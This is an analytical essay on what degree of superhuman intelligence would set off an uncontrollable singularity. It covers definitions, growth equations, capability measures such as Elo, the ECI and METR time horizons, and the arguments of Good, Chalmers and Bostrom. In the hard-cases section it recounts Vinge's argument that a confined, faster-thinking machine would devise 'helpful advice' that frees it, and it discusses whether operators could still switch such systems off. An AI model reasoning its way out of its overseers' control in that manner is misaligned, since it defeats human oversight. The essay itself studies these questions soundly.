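# How much more intelligent than humans an agent must be to trigger an uncontrollable technological singularity

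## The question and the meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology grows so fast that people can no longer control or reverse it. The best-known account of how one might begin comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore build successors better than itself. Good had in mind a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person, but many later writers have supposed that a slight lead would be enough. The question is how much more intelligent than humans an agent would have to be to trigger a singularity.

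This question combines three others, which are what starts runaway improvement, what extends it from software to the physical world, and what puts it beyond human control. The answers may differ. A hundred thousand copies of a system no more intelligent than a good AI researcher might be enough to start rapid improvement in software but do little to speed up the building of a factory. People could also be unable to switch off a system that isn't improving.

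*Three types of intelligence explosion*, an analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building new fabrication plants. AI will probably take over the software work first and chip production last, so the process could start in one loop before it spreads to the others. Software improvements alone might be enough for rapid and accelerating progress. If they are not, progress could still accelerate once AI also improves chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. Whether a given AI sets off an intelligence explosion could therefore depend on which loops it can act on.

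### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Authors have used "singularity" to mean quite different things. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) collects meanings that include accelerating change, technology that improves itself, the emergence of superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) and a horizon past which prediction fails. Some of these involve superhuman intelligence, some involve irreversible change and some involve a loss of control, but few involve all three.

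The oldest use of "singularity" is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The one-sentence remark follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. It doesn't mention intelligent machines, so this sense of "singularity" doesn't require superhuman intelligence. It does suggest an irreversible change, but Ulam does not record whether anyone would be in control afterwards.

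Good's "intelligence explosion" is about machines from the start. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so the definition requires superhuman intelligence but not a loss of control. He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2005) omits it in *The Singularity Is Near*, as does the collection of Good's remarks at organism.earth. That collection also includes Good's opinion that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which suggests that he did not take a loss of control for granted.

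Vinge popularized the modern use of the word, starting with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist, and wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

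Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge extended his idea of a horizon to include runaway change. He described a point at which "our models must be discarded" and change runs away "beyond any hope of control". Computers were only one way to get there. Large networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the brain. Any of these routes had to produce something smarter than a human. "Superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress of that kind. Vinge's sense therefore requires superhuman intelligence and includes loss of control, and his talk of a "Post-Human" era suggests that the change would probably be irreversible.

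Being unable to predict what a superior intelligence will do is a reason to worry about control, but it does not mean that control has been lost. Someone playing against a strong chess program, for example, cannot predict its moves but can still turn it off.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued from the history of technology rather than from any particular machine. Each generation of tools helps to make the next, and success attracts more money, so growth accelerates. By his account, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and roughly every year by the end of the century. Kurzweil's Singularity is the period when the growth curve becomes so steep that it looks vertical to an ordinary human observer. His 2005 book defines it as a period of change so fast and deep that human life will be "irreversibly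 transformed". This definition includes irreversibility but not superhuman intelligence, which Kurzweil treats as a result of the trend and the driver of its later stages.

Kurzweil's position on control is less clear. In the 2001 essay he describes progress as getting "out of our control" and calls the belief that people can pull the plug an illusion. In the 2005 book he writes that "we will gain power over our fates". The two statements are consistent only if "we" means different people, since he expects many humans to merge with their machines and the unenhanced to fall behind. Growth rates clearly stay finite in both texts, and Kurzweil never predicted a literal infinity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's meaning and far from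 Vinge's.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. In the strong form of accelerating change, technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which makes the future fairly predictable, whereas Vinge's event horizon makes it unpredictable. A century of smooth data on computer prices therefore supports accelerating change and, if anything, counts against the event horizon.

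### How AI systems improve

More recent definitions from economists and mathematicians use only rates of growth, not minds or horizons. Applying them to AI requires knowing what goes into building a better AI system.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A developer trains a network by running data through it and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. This takes compute, the processing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. More compute, better data and better algorithms (the designs of networks and the procedures for training them) generally produce more capable systems. Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, which they call algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham,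 Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

Better algorithms come largely from experiments. Researchers rarely know beforehand which change will help, so they compare trial models trained with and without it. These experiments also need compute, which takes chips away from training the next product or serving customers.

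Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) applies the term whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon taper off. Others use it only for a process that runs without people. In Ord's broader sense, it has been under way for some time. In 2016 researchers used a neural network to find better methods for training other networks, and in 2022 an AI system found faster ways to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a network's computing time.

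By 2026 AI was contributing more broadly to AI research. AI research agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, help write the code for new AI systems. They also run experiments in a loop, making a change, training a model, checking the result and trying again. Leading companies talk about giving AI more and more of the work of designing its successor. Agents may still lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues include this lack of taste among the ways a shortage of human labour could hold the process back.

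A system can become more efficient without becoming more intelligent. If it becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, each as intelligent as before. Many recent models of runaway growth are about this kind of efficiency, and Ord points out that they really describe a "labour explosion". Ord treats this as a rough lower limit, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

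### Four patterns of growth

Exponential growth is only one of several growth patterns, though people often use "exponential" for anything that grows alarmingly fast. For example, four quantities could all start at 2 and reach 4 after a year while growing in different patterns.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 2 each year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
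| Exponential: double each year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential: square each year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Finite-time singularity: double, with each doubling taking half as long as the last | 2 | 4 | no finite value | – | – |

The exponential quantity keeps growing by 100 per cent a year, but it can still take people by surprise. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than one per cent of the water, goes on holiday, and returns seven doublings later to find the whole lake covered. The lily pads grew at the same rate throughout. An exponential curve has no natural "knee" where growth turns explosive, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

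Under the squaring rule, growth is super-exponential because the percentage increase itself rises each year, from 100 per cent in the first year to 300, then 1,500, then 25,500. The quantity is still finite at every date. Kurzweil's fitted curve for computer prices is also a double exponential, so it too stays finite at every date.

The last row differs in kind from the others because its quantity grows without limit within two years. The first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the next three, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. All four rows are identical after one year, so someone with only the starting and one-year figures could not tell them apart, and short records of AI progress have the same limitation.

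Economists usually write such processes as a single equation,

$dA/dt = kA^p$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $p$ sets how strongly the present level feeds back into the speed of improvement. An exponent of 0 gives linear growth and an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. Anything above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. Small differences around 1 matter enormously. Suppose $A$ starts at 1, growing at a pace that would double it each year. After 14.4 years, an exponent of 0.9 has brought it to about 1,000 and an exponent of 1 to about 22,000, while at 1.1 it has passed every finite value. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity across many models: even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

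That family of equations doesn't include the squaring rule, which requires the speed of improvement to be proportional to $A \log A$. This rises faster than $A$ but more slowly than $A$ to any power above 1. Ord argues that economists have overlooked such growth because of the equations they habitually use, and so have tended to treat all super-exponential growth as if it ended in a singularity. Ord also argues that the range between exponential growth and growth that ends in a singularity looks narrow only to someone who has already assumed a power law and is asking which power.

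In the economists' definition, given by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress is a self-sustaining acceleration when it keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their test uses an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Growth accelerates if a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than one per cent, counting every route by which the one affects the other, and fizzles out if the rise is smaller. The test doesn't specify a level of intelligence or who is in charge. Nor does it require the acceleration to be irreversible, since the elasticities can fall as some input runs short, and the acceleration then stops. On their rough calibration of September 2026, self-sustaining acceleration would require a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index,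 a single score that combines many AI benchmarks, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimated the actual figure at around 9 per cent and increasing.

Mathematicians define a singularity as growth that passes every finite value before a fixed date. This is a property of an equation, and it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, irreversibility or loss of control. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth, which is much narrower than what Good meant by the phrase. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity, and shows that even in theory the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero. The usual view is that such a curve might fit for a while and then stop fitting, much as exponential growth in an animal population turns out to be the early part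 of an S-shaped curve. Even if the curve fitted for only a few months, AI might advance across an enormous range of capability in that time.

### Three hard cases

The Industrial Revolution permanently changed human life, and once several countries had industrialised, no government could have stopped it. It was not a singularity by Good's or Vinge's definition, because no superhuman intelligence took part. Von Neumann's phrase, as Ulam reports it, is loose enough to include it, since eighteenth-century village life did not continue. Kurzweil's definition would also include it if read literally, though Kurzweil plots the Industrial Revolution as one milestone among many on a longer curve. The broad definition, a loss of control brought about by speed, excludes it because it took generations, which gave parliaments time to pass and amend factory laws.

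The growth definitions give a less clear answer, because whether human history meets them depends on whether one counts people as an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below one, so steady progress has taken ever more research effort. With the number of people held fixed, there was no self-sustaining acceleration. But the population was growing, and the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord summarises, found that over the last million years its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. When Kremer modelled technology and population as each increasing the other, the model produced a finite-time singularity without any intelligence greater than a human's. The actual growth rate of world population has been falling since the 1960s, so the model no longer fits.

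Next, suppose that AI progress runs at ten times its usual pace for two years and then drops back. This is not a finite-time singularity, and it fits the economists' definition only while the pace is still climbing, because a steady tenfold pace is not an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect that real accelerations may well be temporary spurts like this, and think even one of these would be notable. Whether the spurt meets Good's definition depends on how far AI advances during the two years. Two years at ten times the pace of 2019 to 2026 would bring twenty years of progress, enough to multiply algorithmic efficiency more than a hundred million times if there were still better algorithms to find. Safety researchers, company boards and legislatures would have two years to do what they would otherwise have done in twenty. If something irrecoverable happened in that time, the later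 slowdown would not undo it. A short burst can therefore satisfy the broad definition, while growth that accelerates for decades under firm control does not.

In the remaining case, growth is fast but people can still stop it. For example, AI systems in a few data centres might improve super-exponentially while their operators remain able to cut the power and willing to do so if necessary. This would be an intelligence explosion as Good described it, including the docile machine, and it would meet the economists' test. It would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense or in the broad sense of growth beyond control.

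Vinge doubted that this situation could last. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, over some years of the person's own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. That argument depends on how fast and how clever the machine is, but Vinge also made one about how people behave. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, he wrote, work would go on, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If that is right, AI progress could pass beyond human control while the owners of the machine could still switch it off, and the machine's margin over human intelligence would have little to do with it.

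## Whether "more intelligent than humans" can be given a number

Saying how much more intelligent a machine is than people requires a scale that can measure both. Such a scale needs an agreed definition of intelligence and equal units, so that a ten-point gap means the same thing anywhere on it. Ord observes that the lack of an agreed definition is well known, but that few people notice the problem with the units.

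### Capability or the ability to learn

Most AI research treats intelligence as breadth of capability, measured by how many kinds of task a system can do about as well as a person. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what was built into it, how much practice it got and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Skill is the product of intelligence under this definition. If two people speak equally good Finnish, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten, they would get the same score on a Finnish exam, but the faster learner would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

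How today's systems compare with humans depends on whether intelligence is defined by performance or by learning efficiency. Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, so a model can draw on more law, chemistry and Finnish than any one person knows and still be a very inefficient learner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems already pass, while Chollet's efficiency-based definition, which he tests with a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, can be so narrow that it measures skill at one class of puzzle. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of it.

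Runaway improvement depends first on whether a system can do AI research, regardless of how much data it needed to learn how. Learning efficiency probably matters more later, when the research reaches problems unlike anything in the training data and each new lesson requires an experiment.

### IQ points and chess ratings

IQ is the best-known number for human intelligence, but it gives no meaning to "twice as intelligent". Test-makers traditionally rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve. By convention, they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, they could just as well choose 0 and 1. Someone with an IQ of 145 would then score 3, which is not a multiple of the average, 0. The intervals are also conventional, since the step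 from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the ranks are fitted to a bell curve. On that curve, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 300 would not correspond to any place in the ranking.

Chess has a better unit. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Leaving draws aside, player A beats player B with probability

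$P = 1/(1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400})$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. If A has 2,400 points and B has 2,000, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, which is odds of ten to one. Only the gap matters, so a player on 1,400 has the same odds against one on 1,000. Now suppose a chess program starts at 2,000, gains 100 points a year, and keeps playing a person who stays at 2,000.

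| Year | Program's Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds, but has almost stopped when measured by the percentage of games won. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. In chess, "twice as strong" therefore has an exact meaning, which is having twice the odds against any given opponent. Papers that describe progress in chess as linear could equally have called it exponential.

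This works because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning at chess. Most work isn't like that. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one 10 per cent more productive than the other. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1 per cent will nearly always hire the better one, while an employer who can only detect differences of 50 per cent will often choose wrongly. The better applicant's odds of getting the job differ enormously between the two employers, although the productivity gap is the same. So a system that beats a programmer in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 need not be 1,000 times better at programming.

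The choice of units also matters for the growth patterns that economists and mathematicians use to define an explosion. Exponential growth in a quantity is linear growth in its logarithm, so whether AI progress counts as super-exponential can depend on the measure. A finite-time singularity depends less on the measure, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same result on a wide range of measures. The exceptions are pairs of measures where one can rise for ever while the other has a maximum.

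### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used to calibrate their threshold, does for AI models roughly what IQ does for people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$

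Here $C$ is the capability of the model, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so their capabilities differ by three units. Since most benchmarks have several models in common, a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores at once, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

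The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with IQ. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a capability of about 2.6 in the original paper. It scores 150 on the published index because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, chose to put GPT-5 at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The ratio of these scores therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. Epoch AI maintains that equal steps should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the assumed S-curve determines the size of the steps, and that other curves fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and adopted one for simplicity. A more basic difficulty in using the scale for superhuman intelligence is that they fitted it only to AI models, so it has no score for humans.

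METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does measure them against people. It paid skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. The people were also new to the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the code might finish much sooner. The horizon is also not a clean boundary between tasks an agent can and cannot do. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed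 on another third.

Hours have a true zero, so one time horizon can be exactly twice another, but the system with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would turn steady gains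 in ability into exponential gains in horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Equal gains in ECI would then multiply the horizon by equal factors, much as equal gains in Elo multiply the odds of winning, and the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would correspond to a roughly sixteenfold increase.

The human times are also uncertain, because few people attempted each task and nobody completed some of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty and finds that the doubling times change by less than 10 per cent, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A claim about the trend is therefore better supported than a claim that some model can now do a day's work.

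A time horizon could even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares it to an engineer's mean time between failures. A machine that makes one mistake in every 100 operations runs for an average of 100 operations between mistakes, and one that makes one in every million runs for a million. If a machine never makes a mistake, the average is infinite, though its accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the first machine's. A pocket calculator has more or less reached that point in multiplication. An infinite METR horizon would mean that a system did tasks of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or producing original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with less compute.

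### Uneven abilities

Systems in 2026 are far better at some things than at others. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that even the order of the leading models changes with the subject of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

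The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is wider. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

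In November 2026, METR published its latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way developers train the models may be part of the reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

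There may never be a single date on which AI passes the human level. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a system could be well past human performance in proving theorems and still need a competent manager to tell it which experiments are worth running. Lewis adds that human abilities look even only because humans are the standard of comparison. If bats were the standard, humans would look excellent at seeing and very poor at sonar.

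### Faster, more numerous or better

An AI could be ahead of humans in some ways and behind in others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer.

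The first case is a researcher of ordinary human ability who runs 1,000 times faster than a person. It does nearly three years of thinking in a day and a thousand years of thinking in a year. The rest of the world would seem painfully slow to it, and a month-long training run would feel like 83 years. But a person with enough time could have had any of its ideas. Its scores on the ECI and METR's time horizon would be the same as those of a researcher running at normal speed, because both measure whether a system succeeds, not how quickly.

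A million ordinary researchers do a million years of work each year, 1,000 times as much as one researcher who works 1,000 times as fast as each of them. Which side finishes a job first depends on whether the work can be divided. If a proof needs 50 ideas that each build on the last and take an ordinary researcher a year to find, the million would need about 50 years, perhaps fewer if some of them get lucky, and the fast researcher would need 18 days. But if the job is to check a million separate designs and each takes an ordinary researcher a day, the million finish in a day and the fast researcher takes almost three years. No scale that ranks one side as more intelligent than the other would predict both results.

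A mind with ideas no human could have is harder to compare with a faster mind or a larger group of minds, since no amount of ordinary thinking would produce those ideas. Bostrom compares it with the way people differ from animals, which is not only in speed or numbers. Vinge similarly doubted in 1993 that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Bostrom thought a superintelligence of any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, their differences matter most at the start, when a system has to work with the abilities it already has.

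### Whether minds above the human level differ in kind

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a mind of this last sort is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the result in the theory of computation that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. He argues that something similar is true of understanding. He calls people "universal explainers", because he holds that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. On this view, an AI might think faster or hold more in memory, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand. Vinge's dog is then no guide to how an AI would compare with people, because the only difference in kind is between minds that can create explanations and minds, like the dog's, that can't.

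Others see the human range as a small part of a long scale. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, although people picture them at opposite ends. Bostrom thinks humans are probably about the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they started one as soon as they could. The human brain also had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, limits that don't apply to a computer in a data centre.

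The argument depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory". A language model with 500 billion adjustable numbers does about a trillion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word that it produces. A person could do the same arithmetic with pencil and paper, but at one operation per second a single word would take about 32,000 years, and the person could follow every step without necessarily understanding the sentence. Deutsch could reply that people have always extended their memories with writing and machines, and that a good explanation is much shorter than the calculation it replaces. Even if that is so, his conclusion requires every important explanation to be short enough for a person with such aids to grasp, and the result about computers does not establish this.

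The room for improvement above human ability varies from one activity to another, which also weakens the idea of a long scale. Nothing can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child. The best chess programs never lose to people, but Lewis attributes this more to avoiding clear mistakes than to finding moves no human could invent. These programs draw against each other so often that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that heavily favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Nobody knows how much room for improvement above human ability there is in AI research.

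Deutsch's argument rules out less than he thought, since it leaves open Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would end the human era. A researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, or a million researchers who never sleep, would be universal explainers in the same sense as people, but people might still be unable to keep up with them.

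## The argument that slightly more than human intelligence is enough

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because it only compares a machine with its designers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in a few sentences, which amount to these steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
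2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed this machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and an intelligence explosion follows.

Good wrote "far surpass", but his reasoning works equally well without "far". If a machine is the best its builders could design, and it is even slightly better at design than they are, it should be able to design a machine slightly better than itself.

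The steps do not show that the total improvement would be large. Each machine could be better than the last while all of them stayed below some fixed level, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing premise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

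1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore AI++ will one day exist.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also added the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or, most likely in his view, a decision not to build them.

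Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Developers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built in either way should soon have a better successor. But if they build it by copying a human brain into a computer, making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises by some percentage, skill at designing intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. Suppose people score 100 on some suitable measure, and the best machine they can design scores 101. The machine is 1 per cent better than its designers, so, by the thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 1 per cent better than the best they could design, and scores at least 102.01. The next scores at least 103.03, and the 463rd scores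 over 10,000, a hundred times the human level. Reaching that level would take 49 machines with an initial lead of 10 per cent, and 4,608 with a lead of 0.1 per cent. If the thesis holds, any lead is enough, and a smaller one only makes the series longer.

A longer series might not take much more time. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI designers whose speed doubles after every two subjective years of work. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so any number of them would fit within four calendar years. Chalmers combined the two ideas in a series where each machine is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. By the 49th machine, speed would have increased by a factor of more than 500 trillion. He accepted that physical limits would interrupt such a series, but argued that it could go far beyond human ability first.

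The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricted it to measures that fit ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent than whom.

### The crossover in a laboratory of 1,000 researchers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the same process in terms of design effort. In this model, a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it, weighted by quality, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each unit of improvement takes. The "crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point after which the system itself contributes most of this effort.

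Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 equally able researchers and measures its AI's contribution by how many such researchers it would take to do the same work.

| AI's contribution, in researchers | Total effort | AI's share | Rise in total effort if the AI's contribution doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 91% | 91% |

In the first row, doubling the AI's productivity would hardly change the laboratory's pace. The crossover comes in the second row. In the third, the pace depends almost entirely on how good the AI is, so each improvement in the AI speeds up the next.

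Now suppose the AI is a single system that works at the same speed as the researchers and is 10 per cent more productive than any of them. It would do only about 0.1 per cent of the work. But 10,000 copies of a system one-tenth as productive as a researcher would reach the crossover, provided their work could simply be added up. Being more productive than each researcher is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the crossover.

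A laboratory also relies on other people's chips, software and papers to develop its products. If that outside work were worth another 4,000 researchers, the crossover would come at 5,000. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates how weak the feedback can be when most inputs come from elsewhere. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

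### One mind against a research community

Good compared his machine with "any man", and Chalmers compared AI+ with the most intelligent human. But no single person designed any of today's leading AI systems. The machine should instead be compared with a community of thousands of people, including their computers, published results and division of labour. In the example above, the community should score 100. A machine could be more intelligent than each member of the community and still be worse than the community at designing machines. It might then be unable to design a machine better than itself, and the series would stop.

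The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project could gain a large lead over the rest of the world, and that self-improvement past a critical point might reach superintelligence within weeks. Hanson thought progress comes mostly from many small innovations, scattered among people and firms who trade and copy them, so no one project was likely to match everyone else combined. He also asked why other tools that help improve themselves had not led to runaway growth. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, for example, had proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, but his group never outgrew the rest of the industry.

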